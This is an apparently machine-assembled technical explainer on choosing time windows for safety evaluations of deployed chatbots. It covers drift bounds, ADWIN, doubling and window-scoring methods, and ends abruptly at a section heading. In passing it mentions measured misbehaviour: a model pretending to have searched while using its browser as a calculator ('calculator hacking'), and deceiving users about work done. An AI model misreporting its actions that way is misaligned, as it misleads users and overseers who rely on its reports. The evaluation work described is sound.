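# How far back should safety evaluations of deployed AI models reach? Adaptive windows and changing inputs

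## Why the evaluation of a deployed model needs a time window

A safety evaluation tests whether, and how often, an AI model does something its developer does not want, such as deceiving a user about the work it has done or writing sexual content that the developer's rules forbid. Many evaluations use prompts written for the test, or real prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. These prompts are good for finding weak points but much worse for showing how common a failure will be in ordinary use, because ordinary users rarely send anything like them. To estimate how common a failure will be, a developer can test the model on prompts that users have actually sent.

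A company that has run a chatbot for a year could test on conversations from the last week, the last three months or the whole year. Conversations from a year ago may no longer resemble what users send today. Last week's probably do, but a failure that occurs once in many thousands of responses may appear in them only two or three times, too few to estimate its rate well. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) faced this choice with ChatGPT traffic at OpenAI, and they write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the best window is not obvious.

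Computer scientists have worked on the underlying problem since about 1990. Their basic answer takes only a few lines of algebra, but it is unclear whether its assumptions suit chatbot traffic.

### The vocabulary

The failure rate is the share of a model's responses that show a particular kind of misbehaviour, often expressed per 100,000 responses. For example, Williams and colleagues tracked "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Its rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 35.2 per 100,000, or about one response in 2,800.

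The window is the recent period that the evaluation data come from, and its length is how far back the evaluation reaches. Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the distribution that the data come from, that is, in how often each kind of case occurs.

"Concept drift" is a messier term. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, use it for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and right answers, and then separate out "real" concept drift, where the right answer for a given input changes. Their example is a reader of property news. While she is looking for a flat, articles on dwelling houses are relevant to her; once she has bought one and starts planning a holiday, the same articles are irrelevant. Nothing about the articles has changed. The narrow sense is the useful one for evaluation, because it keeps a change in the right answer apart from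 a change in the inputs. (The survey calls the latter "virtual" drift, and lists several incompatible meanings that other authors have given to that phrase.)

Prompt shift is a change in what users send to a model while the model stays the same. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) call it "natural prompt distribution shift" in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They measure it against the prompts that a model saw in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that teaches it to follow instructions. An evaluator instead measures how far today's prompts have moved from those recorded earlier.

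### Inputs, standards and models

A chatbot's failure rate depends on the inputs, the model that responds to them, and the standard a grader (a person or another model) uses to decide whether each response is misbehaviour. Any of these can change while the chatbot is in service, and each kind of change makes old data outdated in a different way.

Suppose a model fails in one of every 1,000 coding conversations and never in any other kind. If coding grows from 20% to 40% of traffic, the overall failure rate doubles from 20 to 40 per 100,000 conversations, although the model has not changed. An evaluator using only the older conversations would report half the current rate.

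The standard for grading responses can change too. A developer may rewrite its content policy, so that a response that was acceptable in March violates the policy in June. The facts can also change. A response that correctly named the prime minister last year would be wrong now if someone else has taken office. Policy changes are fairly easy to deal with, since a developer can regrade all the responses by one rule. Williams and colleagues kept the instructions to their graders fixed so that the same measurement applied before and after a release. Changes in the facts are harder to deal with, because someone has to notice which answers they affect.

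Developers also replace their models every few months, and in between they alter the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Responses recorded before such a change come from a product that no longer exists. Recorded inputs remain more useful, because a developer can replay them by giving the candidate model an old conversation up to the user's last message and letting it write the next response. With replay, a window can usefully reach back past the last change of model, and its length should depend mostly on how fast the inputs drift. Replay is imperfect, though, because a recorded conversation usually contains earlier answers from the old model, and the user might have replied differently to another model's answers.

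### How long the window should be

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, split the error of an estimate from past data into two parts, which makes it easy to derive the trade-off in choosing how much past data to use. For example, a developer could grade one response at each time step, record 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and estimate today's failure rate by averaging the last k results.

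Statistical error comes from having only a finite sample. If the k results are independent, the standard deviation of their average is at most 1/(2√k). Theorists usually drop the constant and write 1/√k. Halving this error takes four times the data.

Drift error comes from using data that no longer match the present. Assume that the failure rate changes by at most D from one step to the next. The result from one step ago then came from a rate within D of today's, the result from two steps ago from a rate within 2D, and the oldest of the k results from a rate within (k − 1)D. An average cannot be further off than its worst member, so the drift error is at most (k − 1)D. Adding the two parts gives

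error ≤ about (k − 1)D + 1/√k.

*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) gives this bound for estimating a model's present error from batches of past data, which is very nearly the evaluator's task. The first term grows with k and the second shrinks, so some k minimizes the bound. Replacing k − 1 by k and setting the derivative to zero gives k = (2D)^(−2/3), where the bound equals 1.5 × (2D)^(1/3). The best window is therefore of order D^(−2/3) and the error of order D^(1/3).

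The calculations below use D = 0.001, which means the failure rate can move by a tenth of a percentage point per step.

| Window length k | Drift part, kD | Statistical part, 1/√k | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.316 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.030 | 0.183 | 0.21 |
| 63 | 0.063 | 0.126 | 0.19 |
| 125 | 0.125 | 0.089 | 0.21 |
| 250 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 1.03 |

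The best window is about 63 steps, with an error bound of about 0.19. A window half or twice that length raises the bound only slightly, but one sixteen times too long makes it worthless, since no estimate of a share can be off by more than 1. Having a million old results on file is therefore no better than having a thousand, because results beyond the most recent hundred or so add more error than they remove. The error bound grows with the cube root of the drift rate, so drift must be eight times slower for the bound to halve, and the best window is then four times as long.

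An error of 0.19 is 19 percentage points, far too large to measure a failure that occurs 35 times in 100,000. But the calculation is pessimistic in two ways. First, it allows only one graded response per step, while a popular chatbot could supply thousands a day. With B responses per step, the statistical part becomes 1/√(kB). For B = 1,000 and the same D, the best window shrinks to about 6 steps and the bound to about 0.019, a tenth of each, so the best window is shorter when traffic is heavier. Second, 1/√k covers the worst case, a failure rate near one half, and the count of a rare event varies much less than that. Rare failures need a separate calculation because the assumed drift is also too large for them. At 0.001 per step, it is nearly three times the whole rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

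### Where the formula comes from

The theory began with a slightly different task, learning a rule that sorts examples into two classes while the correct rule keeps changing. Helmbold and Long (1991), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples*, proved limits on how fast the rule can change before any learner loses track of it. Their fuller paper, *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (1994), uses Rip van Winkle's twenty-year sleep to introduce the question of how long someone can nap before losing touch with the world. In their model, the inputs come from a fixed distribution and only the right answers change, which is concept drift in the narrow sense. Their method in effect uses a time window, since it ignores every example beyond a certain age and picks the rule that disagrees least with the rest.

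*Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) also let the distribution of the examples change, by a bounded amount per step. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) showed that a learner can stay within ε of the best available rule if the drift per step is at most of order ε³ (ignoring a logarithmic factor and the complexity of the rules), and that no learner can tolerate more drift than that. A drift of D per step therefore means an error of order D^(1/3), and no learner can improve on this rate, which is the one in the formula.

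Early papers measured drift by how much the whole distribution changed, so every difference between old and new data counted in full. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) replaced this measure with discrepancy, the largest change in expected loss for any rule under consideration. For an evaluator with one model and one kind of failure, discrepancy is the change in the failure rate. If users switch from essays to tax questions in a month but the model fails equally often on both, the discrepancy for that failure is zero, and the old essays are still good data for estimating its rate.

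### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation requires knowing D, or at least an upper bound on it, in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal call that requirement unrealistic, and Han and colleagues say that such information is generally unavailable in practice. A developer would have to know how fast the failure rate can change before knowing the rate itself, and would have to estimate both from the same scarce failures. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) adds that without knowing the pattern of change, one cannot tell in advance which windows are worth trying.

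A cautious guess at D doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a developer has 100,000 results on file and assumes D = 0.001 when there is no drift. The formula gives a window of 63 and a statistical error of about 0.126, while averaging all the results would have given about 0.003. If D is actually 0.01, the same window gives a bound of about 0.76, while the best window, about 14, would have given 0.41. Even with the correct D, the formula can give a short window when a long one would be nearly harmless. Mazzetto and Upfal construct such a case, in which the distribution moves by exactly D at every step but keeps swinging back, so it is never further than D from where it is today. Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes*, posed the open problem of matching the guarantee without knowing the drift. Methods that choose the window from the data have since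 solved it.

The formula also assumes gradual change. Gama and colleagues distinguish sudden, incremental, gradual and recurring drift, and note that real data often mix them. A chatbot's failure rate may jump overnight when its developer edits the system prompt or connects the model to a new tool. To cover a single jump of ten percentage points, D would have to be 0.1 at every step, and the best window would shrink to about three steps, even if the failure rate was stable on every other day. Change can also recur. If students come back every September, last September's conversations may be a better guide to this September than July's, but a window that runs back continuously from today can't include last September without also including July.

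The 1/√k term applies only when observations are independent, and chat data often are not. One person may send forty variations of a request, or a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards may spread through a forum and arrive from hundreds of accounts in an afternoon. A hundred near-copies carry far less information than a hundred unrelated prompts, so the true statistical error is larger than the formula gives. Hanneke and Yang allow for dependence that fades with time by using only data points spaced at regular intervals within the window, which makes the observations nearly independent but reduces the sample size. This would help more with a burst of copies in one afternoon than with a prompt that circulates for months.

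Another assumption is that change does not depend on the evaluator or the model. Helmbold and Long let an adversary choose how the right answers will change, but the adversary must fix the whole sequence before any examples exist. They contrast this with work by Kuh, Petsche and Rivest, whose adversary could see the earlier examples first. People who try to get forbidden content out of a chatbot are much closer to the adversary in that earlier work, because they see what the model refuses and then try something else. Well-meaning users respond to the model too, for instance by giving it harder work once they find it can handle it.

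Finally, past data has to contain the kinds of input that the model will receive in the future. The formula treats the present as a slightly shifted version of recent data, and a longer window can only add more of what users have already sent. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show robustness to a step change in what a model can do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of such a change. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from those failures before restoring access.

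## ADWIN: dropping old data when a change is detected

The known-drift formula works only if someone supplies D, the fastest change per step. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN ("adaptive windowing"), an algorithm that doesn't need D. ADWIN grows the window while its older and newer parts have similar averages, and drops the oldest data when the averages are no longer similar. The user chooses only a confidence parameter, δ, which controls how readily ADWIN drops data.

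### The algorithm and its two thresholds

ADWIN works on a stream of numbers between 0 and 1. In a safety evaluation, these would be the graded responses, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. At every step the algorithm does the following:

1. Add the newest observation to the window, W.
2. Go through every way of splitting W into an older part, W₀, and a newer part, W₁, and compare the two averages.
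3. If the averages differ by more than a threshold, ε_cut, for any split, drop the oldest data and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise keep W and report its average.

Let n₀ and n₁ be the numbers of observations in W₀ and W₁, and n their sum. The rigorous threshold is

ε_cut = √( (1/(2m)) × ln(4/δ′) ), where m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) and δ′ = δ/n.

Here m is the effective sample size of the comparison. It is always below the size of the smaller part, so no amount of old data can make up for having only a few new observations. ADWIN divides δ by n because it tests about n splits at each step, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded observations is likely to be from its true mean, whatever their distribution.

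Like the 1/√k term in the known-drift formula, this threshold covers the worst case, so it is needlessly wide when failures are uncommon. In practice Bifet and Gavaldà use another threshold, equation 3.1 in their paper, which takes account of the variance σ²_W of the observations in the window:

ε_cut = √( (2/m) × σ²_W × ln(2/δ′) ) + (2/(3m)) × ln(2/δ′).

For a stream of 0s and 1s with average p, the variance is p(1 − p). The last term is a safety margin for small samples, where the normal approximation used for the square-root term is poor.

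Suppose a window holds 3,000 older responses with 150 failures (5%) and 1,000 newer ones with 120 failures (12%), with δ = 0.05 and therefore m = 750. The rigorous threshold is about 9.2 percentage points, so the 7-point gap is too small and ADWIN keeps everything. The variance-based threshold is about 5.5 points, so with that threshold ADWIN drops older responses.

### What the guarantees promise

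Bifet and Gavaldà state two guarantees for the rigorous threshold. If every observation in W has the same true mean, ADWIN has at most a δ chance of wrongly dropping data at any one step. If the true means of W₀ and W₁ differ by more than 2ε_cut for some split, then with probability at least 1 − δ ADWIN shrinks W to W₁ or shorter. In the example above, the second guarantee would apply only to a change of more than 18 percentage points, though ADWIN may well catch a smaller one.

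The limit on false alarms applies to each step separately, so δ = 0.002 would still allow up to ten false alarms on average over 5,000 steps. A false alarm makes an evaluator discard good data, which makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it the way stale data do.

There is also a hole in the original proof. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that it treats the length of the window as fixed, when in fact the length depends on the data. Their repair is a threshold that holds for every possible window in a stream of T observations at once:

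ε_cut = √( ln(1/δ)/(2n₀) ) + √( ln(1/δ)/(2n₁) ), with δ = 1/T³.

In the same example, with T = 4,000, the repaired threshold is about 17.6 points, nearly twice the original. Full rigour therefore makes the test less sensitive to changes, and the version people use in practice has the weakest proof.

### Why the window settles at a sensible length

Suppose the failure rate moves steadily in one direction by D per step, and the window holds k observations. Wherever the split falls, the midpoints of the two parts lie k/2 steps apart, so their true averages differ by kD/2. The threshold is lowest for a split down the middle, where m = k/4 and the rigorous threshold becomes √((2/k) × ln(4k/δ)). As the window grows, the gap widens and the threshold falls. They meet at

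k = 2 × (ln(4k/δ))^(1/3) × D^(−2/3).

Once the window is longer than this, ADWIN tends to cut it back. This length is proportional to D^(−2/3), apart from a logarithm that hardly changes. The known-drift formula gives the same scaling, but ADWIN is never given D. Bifet and Gavaldà conclude that ADWIN adjusts the window to the optimal length, up to a constant factor. Komiyama and colleagues later proved that the error per step is of order D^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

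The constant matters, though. For D = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, ADWIN's window settles at about 440 steps, while the known-drift formula gives 63. The average over 440 steps lags the present rate by about 22 percentage points. A 63-step window would lag by about 3 points and have a standard deviation of at most 6 points. ADWIN drops old data only once the drift is statistically unmistakable, and by then the drift error is several times the statistical error.

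Bifet and Gavaldà demonstrate this behaviour on two artificial streams. In the first, the mean jumps from 0.8 to 0.4 at step 1,000. The window grows steadily until the jump, shrinks sharply about 10 steps after it, and then starts growing again. In the second, the mean falls gradually from 0.8 to 0.2 between steps 1,000 and 2,000. ADWIN first cuts the window sharply about 200 steps into the decline, keeps its length roughly constant until the decline ends, and then lets it grow.

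An evaluator shouldn't expect reactions that fast. If the observations are 0s and 1s and ADWIN uses the rigorous threshold with δ = 0.05, the expected gap takes about 37 new observations to pass the threshold after the jump, and a little over 400 in the slide. The demonstrations show the pattern correctly, but graded responses are noisy, so the delays would be longer.

### Saving memory by grouping observations

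Storing every observation and testing every split takes a lot of memory and computation on a long stream. ADWIN2, the efficient version in the same paper, groups observations into buckets. Recent buckets hold one or two observations each, and older ones hold 4, 8, 16 and so on. Each bucket stores only summary figures, such as the sum and variance. When there are too many buckets of one size, the algorithm merges the two oldest into one of double the size. A window of a million observations then needs on the order of a hundred buckets, and ADWIN2 tests splits only at the boundaries between them. It can therefore place a cut precisely in recent data but only roughly in old data.

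Even so, Grulich, Saitenmacher and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing*, found that a standard implementation spent about 98% of its running time checking splits. They made the implementation up to 274 times faster, mainly by moving the checks to a separate thread. That speed matters for sensor networks and payment systems that handle millions of records a second. In a safety evaluation, grading a response takes far more work than storing the resulting 0 or 1, so plain ADWIN would usually be fast enough.

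### Earlier monitors and fading factors

Gama, Medas, Castillo and Rodrigues published a well-known predecessor of ADWIN, the Drift Detection Method, in 2004. It tracks a classifier's error rate p over the i observations since the last reset, along with the standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It stores the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min, and declares drift when p + s rises above p_min + 3s_min.

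The older method takes little computation and is easy to understand, but it averages over everything since the last reset, so it reacts more slowly after a long stable period. If the error rate jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 after 1,000 steady observations, it needs about 67 more to react; after 100,000, it needs about 640. ADWIN with its rigorous threshold needs about 37 and 50, because one of the splits it tests always falls close to the jump. The older method also ignores falls in the error rate, and an evaluator who misses a fall will report a failure rate that is too high.

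*What Changed?* (2026) reports that the Drift Detection Method and a successor raised false alarms on unchanging data at every setting tried. ADWIN could be tuned to raise none, but it then missed 60% of the drifts in SEA, a standard synthetic benchmark. The paper also criticizes detectors that monitor only errors because they raise alarms when the inputs have changed but the right answers have not, and retraining is then the wrong response. Such an alarm is useful to an evaluator, because old data are just as outdated when a change in inputs has changed the failure rate.

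Fading factors avoid detection altogether. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, proposed them for measuring the current error of a model that keeps learning. For observations x₁, x₂, … and a factor α slightly below 1, the method keeps two running totals,

Sᵢ = xᵢ + α × Sᵢ₋₁ and Nᵢ = 1 + α × Nᵢ₋₁,

and the estimate is Sᵢ/Nᵢ. Each observation's weight shrinks by a factor of α at every step, so old data fade instead of dropping out all at once. N approaches 1/(1 − α), which means that α = 0.999 gives the recent past a total weight of about 1,000 observations.

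In that paper's experiments, the researchers fed various error estimates into a standard change detector, the Page–Hinkley test, and introduced a sudden drift into artificial streams. With the average over the whole history, the test missed the drift in seven of the eight combinations of stream and learner, and in the eighth it took nearly 20,000 observations to detect it. With fading factors, it almost always found the drift. On one stream, the delay was 486 observations at α = 0.997 and 872 at α = 0.999. But choosing α amounts to choosing a window length, and the user has to do it without knowing the drift. Fading suits a dashboard that should always give more weight to recent data, but it doesn't tell an evaluator how far back to reach.

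### Alarms for harmful shifts only

Many changes in the data make no practical difference. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test designed to raise an alarm only when a model's risk, meaning its expected loss, exceeds a baseline by more than a tolerance ε_tol. When the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the risk is the failure rate. The test computes an upper confidence bound U on the baseline risk from a labelled sample. As new labelled data arrive, it updates a lower confidence bound L on the risk since deployment and raises an alarm as soon as L > U + ε_tol.

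L has to be valid at all times simultaneously, and an ordinary confidence bound is not. Recomputing an ordinary bound after every observation risks a false alarm each time, and over a long stream one becomes likely. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a common industry practice, a rolling test at the 5% level repeated with each new observation, and found that it gave false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds built for continuous checking, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. This is a much stronger guarantee than ADWIN's, which applies to each step separately.

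In one experiment, a small network was trained on images of handwritten digits and then tested on distorted ones, with a rise in errors of up to 10% tolerated. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, even though it looks like the mildest of the distortions to a human. For prompts too, how different new inputs look is a poor guide to whether they change the failure rate.

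When the data may drift, the test tracks the average risk since the start, so earlier data dilutes a late rise. Suppose the failure rate stays at its baseline for N responses and then rises by 10 percentage points, with a tolerance of 5. The running average needs another N responses to reach the alarm level, even without allowing for noise. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This replaces the lifetime guarantee with a weaker one, that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to harmful shifts, with a detection delay that shrinks as the harm grows.

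A developer can use these tests to decide when to intervene. The tests are less useful for choosing a window, because they don't flag improvements or small changes, and either can make old data misleading.

### What the stream would contain

A change in the stream of 0s and 1s may come from the inputs, the model or the grading. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also lists document retrieval systems, tools, user feedback and refusal policy as sources of change. ADWIN would respond to a change from any of these sources but would not identify which one caused it.

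Replay removes most of the ambiguity because one candidate model answers all the recorded conversations. If the evaluator sorts the results by the date of the original conversation, any change along the stream comes mostly from the inputs.

The grader must stay constant too. Li studied AI judges hosted by an outside company, which can replace the model without notice. A stricter judge makes an unchanged product look worse. To detect this, Li has the current judge regrade a fixed set of human-labeled examples at regular intervals. Changes in users or in the product cannot affect those examples, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. In 60 runs with a real change of judge version, this method attributed the drift to the judge every time. An evaluator with stored responses can regrade them all with one version of the grader.

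Human labels are more trustworthy than AI labels but scarce. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to a mixture of many AI labels and a few human ones. The method averages the AI labels, then corrects this average by the average difference between human and AI labels on the cases that have both. The estimate is unbiased even if the AI grader is poor, though a poor grader makes it noisier.

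### Where ADWIN can mislead an evaluator

ADWIN keeps old data until it finds enough evidence of a change. With 500 older and 500 newer responses and δ = 0.05, its rigorous threshold requires the failure rates of the two groups to differ by about 15 percentage points. If the failure rate rose from 5% to 15%, ADWIN would probably keep all 1,000 responses and give an average of 10%. An evaluator who reports that ADWIN found no change should therefore also report the smallest change it could have detected.

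Komiyama and colleagues prove that with M sudden changes in T steps, the corrected ADWIN's total error is of order √(MT), ignoring logarithms, even when the changes are too small to detect. A change too small to cross the detection threshold is also too small to move the average by much more than the statistical error. This result is reassuring for a failure rate near one half, but less so for a rare failure, because an error that is small in percentage points can be many times the rate itself.

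Slow drift is the harder case in practice. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared rules for deciding when to retrain a model, given a limited number of retrainings. Under gradual drift, models retrained when ADWIN signalled a change reached 55% accuracy after the drift began, against 71% for models retrained on a fixed schedule. The set-up explains much of what Dasari calls ADWIN's blindness to gradual drift. The drift raised a frozen model's error rate by about 26 points over 1,000 steps, and ADWIN's window size was 500. At that rate, the average error in the two halves of a 500-step window differs by about 6.5 points, while the rigorous threshold at Dasari's δ of 0.002 is about 23. An unrestricted window would have kept growing until the difference was large enough to detect. Capping ADWIN's window to save effort may therefore stop it from detecting slow drift.

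Dasari also found the opposite problem. On card-payment data with 3.5% fraud, ADWIN used up its whole retraining budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations. Dasari blames the imbalance between fraudulent and legitimate payments, but rarity alone doesn't seem to explain the false alarms, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for rare events as well as common ones. The inequality does require independent observations, and fraud may well come in bursts, which would violate that requirement.

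Bursts of near-identical prompts to a chatbot would have the same effect. If every prompt arrived in 40 copies with the same result, the correct threshold would be about six times larger (√40) than the one ADWIN uses, so ADWIN would drop old data too often, in response to bursts rather than lasting changes. An evaluator can reduce the problem by grouping near-copies and counting each group once when testing for change, though this makes the sample smaller.

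A developer usually tracks many kinds of failure. Running ADWIN separately on 20 of them multiplies the chances of a false alarm, and the standard correction is to divide δ by 20. This raises the threshold only slightly because δ enters through a logarithm. In the example with 4,000 responses, the rigorous threshold widens by about 11%. Pooling all the failures into one stream would avoid the correction but can hide a change. In one of Li's experiments, quality fell on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the mild version of this drop at any of three grading budgets, while separate monitors for each topic did. Separate streams are the better choice, but each will have its own window, and the rarest failures will tend to keep the longest windows because they give ADWIN so little to detect.

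## Choosing the window without knowing how fast things drift

Under steady drift, ADWIN drops old data too late. Two newer methods try to find the window that best balances statistical error against drift error. Each has an oracle inequality, which guarantees that the method does nearly as well as if the best window were known in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal double the window until older and newer data no longer match. Han and colleagues score every possible window and choose the one with the lowest score. They also start from the evaluator's problem of estimating a fixed model's current error from old and new data.

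### Doubling until the averages disagree

Hanneke and Yang, who posed the open problem, had a method that replaced the drift per step with a number α such that the total drift over T steps grows no faster than T^α. With independent data, their window is about T^(2(1−α)/3) observations. After a million steps, the window is about 10,000 observations if α = 0 and 100 if α = 0.5, so a developer who doesn't know α would still have to guess how far back to look.

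Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm needs no such number. For a single failure rate it works like this:

1. Start with r = 1.
2. Average the latest r results, then the latest 2r results.
3. If the two averages differ by at most 4S(r), double r and go back to step 2.
4. If they differ by more, or if there are fewer than 2r results on file, stop and use the latest r.

S(r) is an upper limit on the statistical error of an average over r results:

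S(r) = [ C₁ + C₂ × √(2 ln(π²/(6δ))) + C₂ × √(2 ln(log₂ r + 10)) ] / √r.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this limit holds for every window the algorithm might try. C₁ and C₂ depend on what the developer is estimating. For a single failure rate, C₁ = 1/2 and C₂ = 1/√2 are large enough, and with δ = 0.05, S(r) is then about 4/√r for any window up to a million results. The log₂ r term is there because the algorithm may try many windows. It stays small because going from one result to a million takes only 20 doublings.

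The algorithm chooses between windows of r and 2r steps without estimating the drift from one step to the next. Each step yields only one graded response, a 0 or a 1, which is too little to measure how far the failure rate moved since the previous step. Doubling the window cuts the statistical error by a factor of about √2. It may also add drift error, but no more than the gap between the true average failure rates over r and 2r steps. Each average is estimated from at least r results, so the gap can be estimated to within about 2S(r).

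If the observed gap is at most 4S(r), the true gap is at most about 6S(r). The proof uses an inflated error bound, 21 × S(r) plus the drift error. Doubling the window lowers the 21 × S(r) term by slightly more than 6S(r), which is enough to offset the largest true gap that can pass the test, so the inflated bound never rises while the algorithm keeps doubling.

If the observed gap is more than 4S(r), the true averages differ by more than 2S(r), so they cannot both lie within S(r) of today's failure rate. This means that at some point in the last 2r steps, the failure rate differed from today's by more than S(r). Every longer window includes that point, which is a good reason for the algorithm to stop.

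### What the doubling method guarantees

According to Theorem 1 in Mazzetto and Upfal's paper, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times the smallest value over all r of

C₁/√r + C₂ × √(ln(ln(r + 1)/δ)/r) + (the largest difference between today's rate and the rate at any of the last r steps).

If the rate moves by at most D per step, this method gives an error of order D^(1/3), the same as the known-drift formula. If nothing has changed, the error is of order 1/√T for T results, apart from a double logarithm. If the distribution moves by D at every step but keeps swinging back, the error is of order D plus the 1/√T term, while the known-drift formula guarantees only D^(1/3). For D = 0.001, these errors are 0.001 and 0.1, ignoring constants and the 1/√T term. Mazzetto and Upfal also show that, for learning a two-class rule, no algorithm can improve on this trade-off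 by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

The theorem compares the algorithm with the window that has the best *bound*, which may not be the window with the smallest error. If a failure rate swings up and down, a long window can average out the swings and give an estimate very close to today's rate by luck. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will find that window.

The bigger problem is that the constants make the threshold too high. The latest r results make up half of the latest 2r, so the two averages can never differ by more than 0.5. But with the constants above, the threshold 4S(r) is still 0.51 at r = 1,024, so the test cannot fail until r reaches 2,048, even if the failure rate jumps from 0 to 100%. At r = 2,048 it fails only if the newer and older halves differ by about 73 percentage points, and with two million results it still takes a difference of about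 3.3 points. These constants are therefore unsuitable for graded responses. A developer could still use the idea with a smaller threshold, but the proof would no longer apply.

Part of the looseness comes from S(r), which assumes the worst case for the statistical error. Mazzetto and Upfal list this as a limitation of their method. They explain that they couldn't substitute an estimate from the data because the proof relies on knowing how much the statistical error falls at each doubling.

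### When new kinds of prompt keep appearing

A developer may also want to estimate the current mix of traffic, such as the share of prompts about coding, tax or medicine. For k categories, the doubling method has a statistical error of order √(k/r), and the developer must know k and keep the categories fixed. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) removes both requirements. Its example is an online retailer whose range of products changes. Chatbot traffic changes in much the same way, since a new image tool brings in new kinds of prompts.

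He measures error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the estimated and true shares. His method estimates the statistical error from the observed shares themselves:

Φ(r) = (1/√r) × Σ √(observed share of category i),

plus a term for the confidence level. Suppose there are 1,000 categories, but ten of them make up 99% of prompts. With 10,000 prompts, √(k/r) is about 0.32, while Φ is about 0.04. A smaller statistical error means that a shorter window will do, so the estimate can follow changes more closely.

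Φ doesn't fall at a predictable rate as the window grows, so Mazzetto needed a different test. The algorithm still doubles the window, but keeps a length as a candidate only if its estimated statistical error, ξ, is lower than at every earlier length. It compares each new candidate's distribution with those of all the shorter candidates. It stops when the distance from any of them is at least 3ξ(shorter) + ξ(longer), and returns the longest window that passed.

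A developer could use this alongside a failure rate for each category. In the earlier example of growing coding traffic, the failure rate within coding never changes, so the developer could estimate the current mix from a short window and that failure rate from a much longer one. This only works if the categories are fine enough that the failure rate within each is stable.

### Scoring every window

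Han and colleagues assume that a developer has a batch of graded results from the same model for each period, say a month. For a window of the last k periods, μ̂ₖ is the average result and nₖ is the number of results. With high probability, the error of μ̂ₖ is at most φ(k) + ψ(k). The drift part, φ(k), is the largest difference between today's true failure rate and the true rate in any of the k periods. The statistical part, ψ(k), depends on the true variance. The developer knows neither part, so the method replaces both with proxies.

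The variance proxy is

ψ̂(k) = v̂ₖ × √(2 ln(2/δ′)/nₖ) + 8M ln(2/δ′)/(3(nₖ − 1)).

Here v̂ₖ is the standard deviation of the results in the window, M is the range of possible values (1 for results of 0 or 1), and δ′ = δ/(3t), where t is the number of periods on file. The formula comes from Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account. This matters a great deal when failures are rare. A 1% failure rate has a standard deviation of about 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the worst case, so the main term is a fifth of what a worst-case formula would give.

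The bias proxy, φ̂(k), is the largest value over all shorter windows i of

|μ̂ₖ − μ̂ᵢ| − ψ̂(k) − ψ̂(i),

or zero if that is negative. In words, compare the window with every shorter one, subtract whatever disagreement noise could explain, and keep the largest remainder. The method then chooses the k with the smallest φ̂(k) + ψ̂(k).

Suppose a developer has graded 5,000 responses a month for a year. The failure rate was 5% for the first nine months and 10% for the last three. For simplicity, the observed rates match the true ones exactly. With δ = 0.05, the proxies are as follows, in percentage points (each figure is rounded separately).

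| Window (months) | Average failure rate | Variance proxy | Bias proxy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 2.01 | 0 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 10.00% | 1.34 | 0 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 10.00% | 1.06 | 0 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 8.75% | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 8.00% | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 7.50% | 0.64 | 0.79 | 1.44 |
| 12 | 6.25% | 0.41 | 2.28 | 2.69 |

The rule picks four months, one too many, so its estimate is 8.75% when the current rate is 10%. Noise could explain a gap of up to 1.92 points (0.86 + 1.06) between the three-month and four-month averages, and the actual gap is only 1.25 points, so the bias proxy stays at zero. The rule still does far better than averaging the whole year, which would give 6.25%.

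The minimized sum is 0.86 points, less than the actual error of 1.25, so a developer can't report the sum as a margin of error. The bias proxy detects only the drift that stands out from the noise, and the drift it misses still affects the estimate.

### Why the rule comes close to the best window

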